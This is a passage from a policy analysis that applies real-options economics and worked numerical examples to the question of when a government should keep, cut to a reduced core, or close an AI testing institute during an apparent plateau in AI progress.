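| 3 months | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 months | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 9 months | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

On these figures, keeping the institute is better only if rebuilding it would take more than six months longer than the warning period. A shorter gap would still do harm, but too little to justify the cost of keeping the institute when the chance of renewed progress is only 0.2.

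The events after GPT-5 give a rough idea of actual warning times. Suppose a government had closed its testing team in autumn 2025, believing that AI had levelled off. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 would have been a fairly reliable sign that it was wrong. Claude Mythos, which was much better at hacking, followed two or three months later. If rebuilding took nine months, the new team would have been ready in late November, six or seven months after it was needed. This is at or slightly above the table's break-even point, so closing the team would have been a small mistake on average. If rebuilding took a year or more, the mistake would have been larger.

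That is only one episode, and a true plateau might end differently. If progress had stopped, someone would have to find a new method, train a large model with it and release it, and outsiders would have a chance to notice at each step. But companies would probably still own the computing power they had built up before the plateau, and could apply it to a new method at once. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and announced o3, with its leap on FrontierMath, three months later.

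Warning time also shrinks as progress speeds up. Moving from tasks that take a person a day to tasks that take a working week requires a little over two doublings, which is about 16 months at the seven-month doubling time METR first published and about eight months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. She means this to illustrate what the trend implies if nothing interrupts it, but even much weaker acceleration would leave a government less time to hire.

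The people best placed to give a warning may learn late. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk from the models concerned was very low, but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one, and METR asked for evidence that would show changes earlier. By then, the acceleration that METR later identified had been under way for about seven months. METR published its estimate of a doubled pace in November, a year after the acceleration began and about half a year after Mythos.

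Some of that delay occurred inside the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a government had to rebuild from nothing, learning of a comparable advance sixteen weeks late would add about 2.5 units to the harm in the example, more than two years of the institute's running costs.

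Governments take time to react even after the evidence is public. In the US, policy changed after Mythos, although METR had published signs of faster progress in January and February. An official who relies on warning should therefore measure it from the day ministers would act, which may be the day of the emergency itself. In that case there is no warning time, and closing in the example is a mistake if rebuilding takes more than six months.

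## Does the evidence still arrive if oversight is closed?

The two-period example assumes that news about AI progress reaches the government whether or not it has kept its testers. Economists call this passive learning, because the information arrives over time whatever anyone decides. The couple with the idle car would hear the employer's decision in March even if they had already sold the car. In active learning, what people find out depends on what they do. An oil company, for example, learns no more about a promising field until it drills. Learning about AI involves both kinds. Anyone can read about a new model on the day of its release, but some facts about it can be learned only if somebody with access tests it.

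### When closing also hides the news

With a rebuilding cost of 3, dismantling the institute was worth 0.8, and keeping it for one more period was worth 0.4. But the 0.8 depends on the government always noticing when fast progress resumes. Suppose a government without testers notices only with probability r. If it doesn't notice, it doesn't rebuild and gains nothing. Dismantling is then worth 0.8r, so keeping the institute is better if r is below 0.5.

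In terms of Bernanke's rule, a government that closes by mistake and notices loses R, while one that doesn't notice loses the whole net benefit, B − c. Keeping the capacity for one more period is better when

c < p × [r × min(R, B − c) + (1 − r) × (B − c)]

When R is 3, the right-hand side is 0.2 × (7 − 4r), which equals the carrying cost of 1 at r = 0.5. The table gives the break-even value of r for other rebuilding costs.

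| Rebuilding cost R | Keeping is better if the chance of noticing is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 100% |

Closing oversight is hard to reverse in practice if nobody knows that the decision has gone wrong. Even if a government could rebuild oversight at no cost, closing it would be a mistake if the government had less than a 29 per cent chance of noticing that it needed to rebuild.

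The 0.4 for keeping assumes that an open institute never misses a resumption. If it would miss one in ten, keeping is worth 0.26, and the break-even r for an R of 3 falls to about 0.33. So the official needs to know how much closing would lower the chance of noticing a resumption, which may be much less than a drop from certain detection to none.

A government without testers might also rebuild unnecessarily. Suppose R = 3 consists of 1 in money and 2 in harm while the capacity is missing, as in a three-month rebuild. A false alarm in a real plateau then wastes 1 on rebuilding and 1 on running the new institute. If public evidence revealed 90 per cent of resumptions but raised a false alarm in 20 per cent of plateaus, dismantling would be worth 0.72 − 0.32 = 0.4, the same as keeping.

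### What testers have found

In a system card, a developer describes a new model and how it performed in safety tests. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found, and none from its American counterpart. Both companies employ their own testers, so AISI probably found vulnerabilities that those testers had missed, although the testers might have found them later. The cards may list none from the American centre because it reported its findings in confidence, or because it found little.

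These discoveries don't bear directly on r, because a flaw in a model's safeguards isn't evidence that AI progress has resumed. They count toward the benefit of having the capacity, and some of that benefit would continue in a plateau, since criminals could keep exploiting flaws in existing models.

Outsiders see only part of what AISI learns. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published after two years of testing, was its first public analysis of the trends it had observed. Until then, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. A UK government factsheet says that AISI tests models before and after release and that its findings help companies strengthen their safeguards. If Britain had closed the institute in its second year, few people outside government and the companies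 would have known what evidence had stopped arriving.

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much an independent evaluator can learn from inside. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Even so, their estimate of a doubled pace was uncertain, and they would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

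That is roughly half a person-year of work. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical specialist costs $350,000 a year, so the work would cost less than $200,000, a tiny part of any testing institute's budget. The constraint was access, which Anthropic controlled.

Access to non-public evidence reduces uncertainty but does not remove it. According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together.

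*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how public and private evidence already differed in Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

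METR had the same problem earlier in the year. In an updated review of Anthropic's February report, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of this evidence only through other joint work with the company. An official relying on published reports would have had only a summary of it to judge.

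Testers can also examine how long their own methods will keep working. In May 2026 AISI published a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee, including how well current methods would hold up as models improve and how those methods could deteriorate.

Ordinary users can't easily judge this, because companies often show them only a summary of a model's reasoning. Judging it also requires comparing successive models. If AISI had closed for two years, a new team could not have filled the gap completely, because companies withdraw old models, though it could still have tested older models whose weights are public.

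### What a government without testers would still learn

Much of the evidence would still arrive. The 2024 and 2025 claims that AI progress had plateaued collapsed within about six months, mostly because of published results from METR and Epoch AI, neither of which is a government body. METR lists earlier pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has also tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal AI agents, and investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR did this work without legal powers, so a government that closed its institute could still read a good deal of serious independent work.

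Commercial data help too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) looked for signs of faster progress in the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this increase in growth comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company speeds up. Revenue also rises only after a company has something to sell, and it doesn't show whether a model can help an attacker.

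A government could also rely on its allies. Britain and the US have agreed to share research and model testing, and in May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute. In June AISI released more of the software behind its evaluations. A small country might reasonably decide that the British tests were enough, but if several governments did the same, they would all be relying on work that none of them was paying for.

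For general progress in released models, r is therefore probably close to 1. If r is 0.9 and R is 3, dismantling is worth 0.72, which is clearly better than keeping oversight. Detecting a much better chatbot is therefore not a sufficient reason to keep a testing institute, because others would notice one too.

The argument is stronger for progress that stays inside a company and for dangerous abilities that nobody outside it can measure. METR could assess the pace of progress inside Anthropic only because the company gave it access. A public body with a legal right to such information would not need permission, but neither AISI nor its American counterpart has that right. Closing either would end a second voluntary source of this information.

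Today's r may also be a poor guide to r after years of an apparent plateau. Many people now watch AI closely because it is changing fast. If progress seemed to have stopped, donors would have less reason to pay private testers, companies would have less reason to give them access, and allied governments might be closing their own institutes. These sources would probably weaken at about the same time.

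Information also has to reach the people who decide. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, the American centre seems to have tested the model only days beforehand, but Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence. The outcome came from a contest among officials and business leaders close to the president. Suppose ministers hear and act on an open institute's warnings with probability s. Keeping the institute is then worth −1 + 1.4s, which is negative if s is below about 0.71, so it is not worth keeping if ministers ignore three warnings in ten.

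### Learning by waiting and learning from use

Several economists have modelled how a government should regulate AI while it is still learning about AI's harms. Their models concern how fast firms adopt or develop AI, and none includes the choice to close a testing institute, so any conclusion about oversight capacity is an inference from them. That inference depends largely on where the economists assume information about harms comes from.

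Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, have society learn by waiting. Industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and an industry that has switched may then be unable to switch back. Let μ be the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, and λ the rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is. While nothing goes wrong, μ falls according to

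dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The number of industries using AI doesn't appear in this equation, so society learns equally fast whether it adopts AI everywhere or nowhere. In their illustration, μ starts at 20 per cent and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8 per cent, and after 40 years about 3 per cent.

The best policy is to adopt the technology first where a disaster would do the least damage, and to extend it as μ falls. Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8 per cent. Faster improvement justifies more caution because a more capable technology would do more damage, and because a short delay matters less when future gains are larger.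 These times depend heavily on the illustration's assumptions that damage is one to five times an industry's output and that half of industries could not switch back.

Taken literally, this model weakens the case for testers, because the danger becomes known over time without anyone's help and r is 1. But the disaster it describes is one nobody could miss, unlike a gradual rise in AI-assisted fraud. Acemoglu and Lensman also say they assumed a constant rate of learning mostly for simplicity, and that early adoption might speed up learning. Their policies need information too. They propose taxes that differ by industry, but say these would require very detailed knowledge of the possible damage. Their alternative is to bar the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen, and someone would still have to identify those uses and judge when to lift the ban.

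*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a society that learns about AI's harms by using it. If AI is harmful, the chance that the government sees a sign of this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so it is certain to find out at full adoption and learns nothing if there is no adoption.

Suppose that full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. With a 40 per cent chance of harm, adoption loses 0.2 per period on average, so a government that expected to learn nothing would not allow it. But if the government can reverse adoption, it can try AI for one period, at an expected loss of 0.2, and continue only if no harm appears. There is a 60 per cent chance of that, and society would then gain 1 in the second period. Without discounting, the trial is worth 0.4 on average,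 so rapid adoption is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period.

If adoption is irreversible, learning has a more complicated effect. The table gives the best first-period level of adoption for the same benefit and damage. It comes directly from Gans's expected payoffs, because some formulas he derives from them in his January 2024 draft contain algebraic errors.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
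|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full | Full | 58% |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% |
| 40% | None | Full | None |

At 30 per cent, a government that would otherwise have adopted AI fully holds some of it back, because it might be unable to undo the damage. At 35 per cent, a government that would otherwise have adopted none tries a limited amount to learn more.

Gans's case for speed depends on someone observing the harms. Return to the 40 per cent case with reversible adoption, and suppose that the government recognises the harm with probability s instead of certainty. If it misses the harm, it lets AI use continue and loses 2 in the second period. The trial is then worth

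−0.2 + 0.6 − 0.4 × (1 − s) × 2 = −0.4 + 0.8s

which is negative if s is below one half. Letting AI spread and dealing with problems as they appear is therefore a reason to pay people to look for the problems. They need not be the people who test models before release. Doctors, fraud investigators and the staff of cybersecurity agencies would notice many harms first, and a government could close its AI institute and still employ all of them.

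Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers discover harm before the public uses the technology. In the 40 per cent case, if a laboratory would find existing harm with probability λ, waiting one period for its results is worth 0.8λ − 0.2 when λ is above 0.25. Below that, even a clean result would not justify adoption. Learning through use is worth 0.4, so waiting for the laboratory is better if λ is above 0.75. A good enough laboratory changes the best policy from rapid adoption to a short delay, and Gans calls better lab learning a potentially fruitful aim for policy. He also warns that laboratories miss some effects, such as how AI changes students' motivation over several years. An AI testing institute resembles such a laboratory, so closing it would lower λ and strengthen the case for learning from the public's experience.

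### Testing before release and speed limits

In the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), developers can try a new system on a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal something useful, but the chance grows less than in proportion to the trial's size. Under one plausible setting, a trial with a quarter of the users needed for certainty has an even chance of revealing something useful. The model's developers are also more optimistic than the rest of society and bear little of the harm to others, so without regulation they release risky systems too widely.

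A tax on expected harm would correct this if the regulator knew what each developer believed. It does not, and a developer could pay less by pretending to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule works better. The regulator allows immediate release if uncertainty is low and otherwise orders a trial of limited size, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or make the developer withdraw it. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, as a voluntary trial of this type.

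This model implies the most for oversight capacity, since its second stage is useless unless someone can understand the results and act on them. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everybody sees the results, but Anthropic's redactions suggest that a real regulator would have to insist on seeing them. The 2025 version of the paper adds that global testing and approval would require large public investment in computing and expertise. A government that had closed its institute could still ban or allow a system, but it could no longer choose to find out first whether the system was safe.

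*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology it can never scale back. The firm learns by doing, as it scales up, and by waiting, as time passes. The two can interact, for example when a side effect appears only after people have used a product for years. The firm either gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure. The regulator never knows more than the firm and doesn't know how the firm learns.

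They prove that the regulator can best protect against the worst case by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and revising the cap as it learns. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A firm may stay below the cap because it has learned something discouraging. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, society also gains from its caution. Among the policies that offer the best guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

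The guarantee equals what the regulator could achieve by running the technology with only its own information. Better information can therefore raise the guarantee but never lower it, so closing a testing institute would either weaken it or leave it unchanged. During a plateau in AI progress, the loss might go unnoticed for years because no firm would be pressing against the cap. When progress resumed, the regulator would be setting the cap from old tests and public news. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor them.

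How much monitoring a regulator needs depends on the rule it enforces. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists what a regulator must observe to enforce six rules for slowing AI development. One would make companies use older models for their own research, so the regulator would have to know which model the researchers were using. Another would reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, so the regulator would have to check how companies classified their computing. Auditors could probably do either with limited expertise in AI. A third rule would cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, which outside assessors could not estimate without testing the models.

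## When should oversight be closed, and is a reduced core better?

The two-period example gives the official only one later chance to decide. A real government can close its testing institute in any year, reopen it later and close it again, and the institute's value rises and falls over time. Economists first solved this kind of problem for mines, which owners run when prices are high and shut when prices are low.

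### Two thresholds instead of one

Brennan and Schwartz (1985), in *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments*, modelled a copper mine that its owner can keep open, close temporarily or abandon. An open mine earns the copper price minus the cost of production. A closed mine earns nothing and needs some upkeep every year, but the owner can pay to reopen it. An abandoned mine costs nothing and never reopens.

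*The Valuation of Multidimensional American Real Options using Computer-based Simulation*, by Cortazar, Gravet and Urzua, lists the original values of the mine at different copper prices. At 40 cents a pound, the mine is worth $4.35m closed and $4.15m open. The $0.2m difference equals the cost of closing, so the owner of an open mine should close it. At 80 cents, the mine is worth $22.88m open and $22.68m closed, so the owner of a closed mine should pay $0.2m to reopen it. At 60 cents, the mine is worth $12.52m open and $12.49m closed. The $0.03m difference is less than the cost of opening or closing, so the owner should leave the mine as it is.

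Avinash Dixit later applied the same idea to firms that enter and leave a market. His version has only two states, which makes it easier to apply to oversight. Let v be what oversight is worth to the country in a year. It changes at random by percentages with a yearly standard deviation of σ, the volatility, and has no upward or downward trend. Running the institute costs c a year, reopening it costs R, closing it costs E, and the discount rate is ρ. The value of being closed, C(v), and of being open, O(v), are then

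C(v) = A × v^α

O(v) = (v − c)/ρ + D × v^(−γ)

where α and −γ are the two solutions for z of ½σ²z(z − 1) = ρ. The term (v − c)/ρ is the expected value of running the institute forever. A × v^α is the value of being able to reopen, which is small when v is low, and D × v^(−γ) is the value of being able to close, which is small when v is high.

The government should close when v falls to a lower threshold, L, and reopen when v rises to a higher one, H. Four conditions fix A, D, L and H:

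O(H) − C(H) = R and O′(H) = C′(H)

C(L) − O(L) = E and C′(L) = O′(L)

Under the first condition on each line, the gain from switching at the threshold equals its cost. Under the second, the two value curves have the same slope there. If the slopes differed, the government could do better by switching slightly earlier or later.

In Dixit's main numerical case, the running cost is 1, reopening costs 4, closing is free, the discount rate is 2.5 per cent and the volatility is 10 per cent. An analyst who assumed that v would never change would close below 1.0 and reopen above 1.1, the running cost plus interest on the reopening cost. The best policy is to close below about 0.77 and reopen above about 1.47. Applied to Britain's AI Security Institute, which spends £66m a year, this policy would keep the institute open until its work was worth less than about £51m a year, and reopen it only when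 the work was worth more than about £97m a year.

Running an institute at a loss makes sense here because closing it gives up value. When v is exactly 1, the institute only breaks even, but it is worth 7.7 open and 6.4 closed.

The gap between the thresholds produces hysteresis. Suppose v falls from 1.2 to 0.7 and then returns to 1.2. The government closes the institute on the way down and does not reopen it. Another government whose v never fell below 0.8 still has its institute, and both governments have acted correctly. Hysteresis may also help explain why the US Congress has not revived its Office of Technology Assessment, which may have been worth slightly more than it cost, but not enough to justify starting again.

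Solving the same conditions for other values shows how the gap changes. The running cost is 1 throughout.

| Volatility | Reopening cost | Trend in v | Close below | Reopen above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | None | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| 10% | 1 | None | 0.83 | 1.24 |
| 10% | 0.1 | None | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| 5% | 4 | None | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| 20% | 4 | None | 0.66 | 1.78 |
| 10% | 4 | Falls 5% a year | 0.91 | 1.89 |

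Even a reopening cost of 0.1, about five weeks' running costs, creates a clear gap. Higher reopening costs and higher volatility widen it. The last row is the most relevant to a plateau in AI progress. If the need for oversight is steadily declining, the government should close at much smaller losses.

The value of AI oversight is unlikely to drift as smoothly as this, because it can jump when a company releases a model that is much better at hacking. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* examines a broader class of random processes and confirms that larger sunk costs tend to widen the gap, but finds that the effect of volatility depends on the process. Dixit also assumes that the firm can reopen instantly and always knows v, while a government needs months to rebuild oversight and may not notice that it should. Both differences make closing riskier than the table suggests.

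### Do managers behave this way?

Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, tested the theory on 285 North American gold mines between 1988 and 1997. They found 86 closures that owners blamed on the low gold price, and 10 reopenings, by searching company announcements and press reports. They estimated how the chance that a mine was open depended on the gold price, its volatility, interest rates, the mine's costs and reserves, and whether the mine had been open the year before.

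Between 1988 and 1993 the gold price fell from about $470 an ounce to $330, and the share of usable mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 per cent. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened. With other factors held at their averages, a mine that was open one year had a 91.5 per cent chance of being open the next, compared with 16 per cent for a closed one.

A manager who recalculated the NPV every year would ignore how much the gold price fluctuated. Moel and Tufano found that greater volatility made owners slightly more likely to keep an open mine open, with a typical increase raising the chance from 91.5 to 94 per cent. They found no significant effect on closed mines, perhaps because so few reopened. Some of the closed mines may have been abandoned, which would exaggerate the hysteresis, but the main results held when they excluded 46 mines that had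 produced nothing for at least two years.

The study is good evidence that managers wait before they switch, but weaker evidence that they wait for the reasons in the theory. As Moel and Tufano point out, a manager's dislike of laying off workers would look the same as a closing cost in their data. They also found that a mine was more likely to stay open if its owner's other mines had low costs or the owner was more profitable overall. If ministries behave similarly, their budgets may lead them to keep institutes they don't need or close ones they do.

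The same pattern seems to hold in other industries. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) describes firms that absorb operating losses for long periods before they leave a market. But these firms are spending their own money, while a public body may run at a loss for years just because its officials find closing it unpleasant.

### Adding a reduced core to the example

The official can also take a middle course, similar to closing but maintaining a mine in Brennan and Schwartz, by cutting the institute to a core that keeps whatever is slowest to rebuild. Suppose that rebuilding from nothing costs R = 6, the core costs 0.3 a year, and restoring the whole institute from the core costs 2. The other figures are as before. The 0.3 is close to the ratio of the Institute for Progress's $26m design for the American centre to its $84m design. The restoration cost of 2 could consist of half a unit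 of extra money plus the harm from a delay of a little over two months.

- Dismantling is worth 0.2 × (8 − 1 − 6) = 0.2.
- Keeping the whole institute is worth −1 + 0.2 × (8 − 1) = 0.4.
- Keeping the core is worth −0.3 + 0.2 × (8 − 1 − 2) = 0.7.

The core is best because it saves 0.7 in running costs and adds only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the expected cost of restoration. The best choice depends on the chance that fast progress resumes within the year:

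| Chance that progress resumes | Dismantle | Reduced core | Whole institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.65 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 1.70 | 1.80 |

Keeping the whole institute is best if the chance is above 35 per cent, keeping only the core is best between 7.5 and 35 per cent, and dismantling is best below 7.5 per cent. Without the option of a core, the official would dismantle at any chance below about 17 per cent.

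The core is worth 0.7 only if it always notices when progress resumes. If it notices with probability 0.7, it is worth 0.4, the same as the whole institute, and at lower probabilities the whole institute is better. This comparison is slightly unfair to the core, because the whole institute can miss things too. If the whole institute would notice 90 per cent of the time, the core needs to notice only 56 per cent of the time.

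Monitoring should therefore be cut last. Each 10 percentage points of lost detection costs 0.1, or £6.6m a year on the British scale, which would pay for about 25 specialists. A core that halved its chance of detection to save money would lose 0.5, more than its whole budget of 0.3. The monitors should concentrate on what the public cannot see, such as progress inside companies and dangerous abilities, because they will hear about better public models anyway.

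After monitoring, the core's next priority should be keeping what money cannot quickly replace, including a few experienced testers with security clearances, access agreements with companies and working relationships with other agencies. The government can cut computing, most test development and research grants first, since it can buy these again. It could also cheaply add the "reserve corps" of private-sector experts that Winter and Bullock suggest it could call on in an emergency. These experts would keep their skills current in their ordinary jobs, but they might all be busy in the same emergency.

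A core can also be too small to be useful. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, studies a similar middle option, a small paid pilot for firms that are unsure whether to adopt AI. He shows that, however uncertain the future is, a pilot is better than waiting only if the expected value of the skills it builds exceeds its cost. Similarly, an oversight core is worth paying for only if it makes restoration faster or detection better. In the example, the core stops being better than the whole institute if restoring from it costs more than 3.5, and becomes worse than dismantling if that cost exceeds 4.5.

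A government could check this with a yearly drill, in which the core calls in its reserves and tests a recent model as if progress had just resumed. If the drill suggested that full restoration would take more than about four and a half months, keeping only the core would no longer be better than keeping the whole institute. If restoration would take more than about six months, closing the core would be better than keeping it.

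### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose building capacity now and regulating later, which they call "radical optionality". The proposal rests on four assumptions: that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity to oversee it takes years. Bullock considers the proposal compatible with other approaches, such as stricter liability for harm or private regulators that the government certifies.

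Besides reporting and transparency duties, Winter and Bullock recommend audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's frontier AI law protects only employees whose work concerns catastrophic risk, so they support a federal bill that would also cover people who report serious dangers when no law has been broken. They recommend antitrust guidance that lets companies share safety information, and joint testing with allied governments. They propose voluntary security standards for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and the government could make those standards a condition of its contracts. Winter and Bullock also want Congress to establish the American testing centre in law, with a wider mandate and more money. In the podcast discussion *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), the work of a properly funded centre includes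 evaluations, standard-setting and security requirements for government suppliers.

Two of the proposals are ways of avoiding irreversible steps. One is to use "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model reaching a certain ability. The other is to oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress would be unlikely to reverse such a ban, or to pass much federal AI law to replace the blocked state laws, since it enacted only 27 bills in 2023.

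Winter and Bullock's most radical proposal is an almost unlimited budget, which they justify by the high stakes. To test this with the example, suppose that the benefit of oversight is 800 instead of 8, which also makes the harm from a gap in oversight a hundred times larger, while salaries and the time needed to rebuild stay the same. Keeping the whole institute is then best if the chance of renewed progress within the year is above about one in 200, and dismantling it is best only if the chance is below about one in 1,200. For a government that believes the stakes are this high, Winter and Bullock are right that the cost of an ordinary testing institute hardly matters.

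High stakes justify keeping the institute only if the government would otherwise lack one when it needed oversight. If it could rebuild the institute in time, closing early would cost only the extra money for rebuilding, whatever the stakes. Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption, that building capacity takes years, therefore matters as much as their claim about the importance of AI. The same reasoning limits how much to spend on readiness. With a benefit of 800 and a 15 per cent chance of renewed progress, an extra £66m a year is worthwhile if it shortens the gap in oversight by about three days. Once the government is ready to test new models on the first day, further spending on readiness has no benefit.

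Winter and Bullock accept that a clear plateau would make most of their policies redundant, but they don't say how a government should decide when a plateau is clear. In the example, a plateau is clear enough when the chance of renewed progress falls below a threshold that depends on how large the government believes the benefit to be. The threshold is 7.5 per cent for a benefit of 8 and less than 0.1 per cent for a benefit of 800.

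Some of their measures could stay in place even then. A reporting duty that requires five companies to send an email every few months is worth keeping at almost any probability, and so are whistleblower protections. The concern with these measures is that the powers might be misused, and a legislature could limit that risk by setting an expiry date.

### How long a plateau should last before each cut

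To use these thresholds, the official needs to know how fast the chance of renewed progress falls while progress stays slow. Suppose again that an apparent plateau is equally likely to be lasting or temporary. The table shows the chance that fast progress resumes in the next year for different median lengths of a temporary slowdown.

| Time without progress | Even chance of ending in 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
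|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 25% | 15% |
| 1 year | 15% | 17% | 12% |
| 2 years | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 years | 1% | 6% | 8% |

After one year, the chance is between 12 and 17 per cent in every column, well inside the range where the core is best. After three years, it is near or below the 7.5 per cent at which dismantling becomes better. It is therefore reasonable to cut to a core after one year and close it after three, even if the official doesn't know how long slowdowns usually last.

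A year should count as quiet only if at least three leading companies released new models and none clearly beat the old records, on tests with enough hard tasks to show an improvement. At the pace of late 2026, METR's time horizon should grow about tenfold in a year, so a flat year would stand out despite measurement error. The tests should cover hacking, biological weapons and AI research, because progress could continue in those areas after stopping in office work. Evaluators with access to the companies should also find no unreleased advance and no growth in how much AI helps with research. If the companies refuse access or release nothing, the year shouldn't count.

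| Quiet period | What the government does |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | Keeps the whole institute, but can repeal restrictions written for more powerful systems |
| 1 to 3 years | Cuts to a core of monitors, cleared testers, access agreements and a reserve list, and runs a yearly drill |
| More than 3 years | Closes the core, archives the tests, and keeps legal powers and reporting duties that cost almost nothing |

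At each stage, the government should keep separate any work on existing models that is worth its cost, such as helping to defend against AI-assisted cyberattacks. It could move this work to a cybersecurity agency and stop it when its yearly value falls clearly below its cost. Dixit's figures suggest a threshold of about three-quarters of the cost, or about nine-tenths if the need is steadily shrinking.

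Reversing a cut should take less evidence than making one. If the core restores the whole institute because of a false alarm, the government wastes 1.5, which is 0.5 to restore it and 1 to run it for a year. If the core ignores a true alarm, the government loses 5. So the core should restore the institute if it thinks the chance that progress has resumed is above about 23 per cent. A single new record in hacking, confirmed by one independent evaluator, would probably be enough, while an anonymous report of a breakthrough usually would not.

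This rule would have changed nothing after the plateau claims of 2024 and 2025, since both collapsed within about six months. Earlier, longer lulls are a harder test. AI funding fell sharply in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and both times interest returned after several years. A government following the rule would have closed its core during each lull, probably rightly, because the systems that followed were still far from dangerous. A lull that began with today's models would be riskier, since a smaller improvement could matter more. A government that puts the benefit much higher than 8 should therefore wait longer than three years, or keep the core until the plateau has lasted as long as those earlier lulls.

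Neither the institute nor a finance ministry that wants the savings should judge whether the institute is still needed, because both have a stake in how the rule is applied. Outside evaluators could certify each quiet year, and a legislature could write the stages into law in advance. Funding would then expire unless AI progress continues, and return automatically if a model passes a set capability threshold.

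## When does the argument from irreversibility fail or count for little?

The argument for waiting rests on a general result that the prospect of learning can be a reason to wait but never a reason to close. Epstein (1980) gives a short proof in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Suppose an official must either close a testing institute for good or keep it, and expects some information before the next decision. Epstein counts one source of information as better than another if nobody, whatever their aims, would do worse by relying on it. Closing is worth the same with either source, because it leaves no later decision to improve. Keeping the institute is worth at least as much with the better source. So if keeping it is best with poor information, it is also best with good information.

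Epstein thought this result trivial, and it does not show that waiting is right. In the two-period example, the official should close the institute at once when the chance of renewed progress is 10 per cent, even if conclusive news is coming. The proof also assumes that closing is final, that there is no option between closing the institute and keeping it, and that keeping it does no permanent harm.

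### When the government can rebuild

If closing can be reversed, the prospect of news can favour closing. Suppose that progress has a 0.3 chance of resuming and that rebuilding costs 3. An official who expects no news keeps the institute, because keeping it for both periods is worth −2 + 0.3 × 8 = 0.4 and closing it is worth 0. An official who expects conclusive news closes it, because closing now and rebuilding only if progress resumes is worth 0.3 × (8 − 1 − 3) = 1.2, while keeping it for one period and then choosing is worth −1 + 0.3 × 7 = 1.1.

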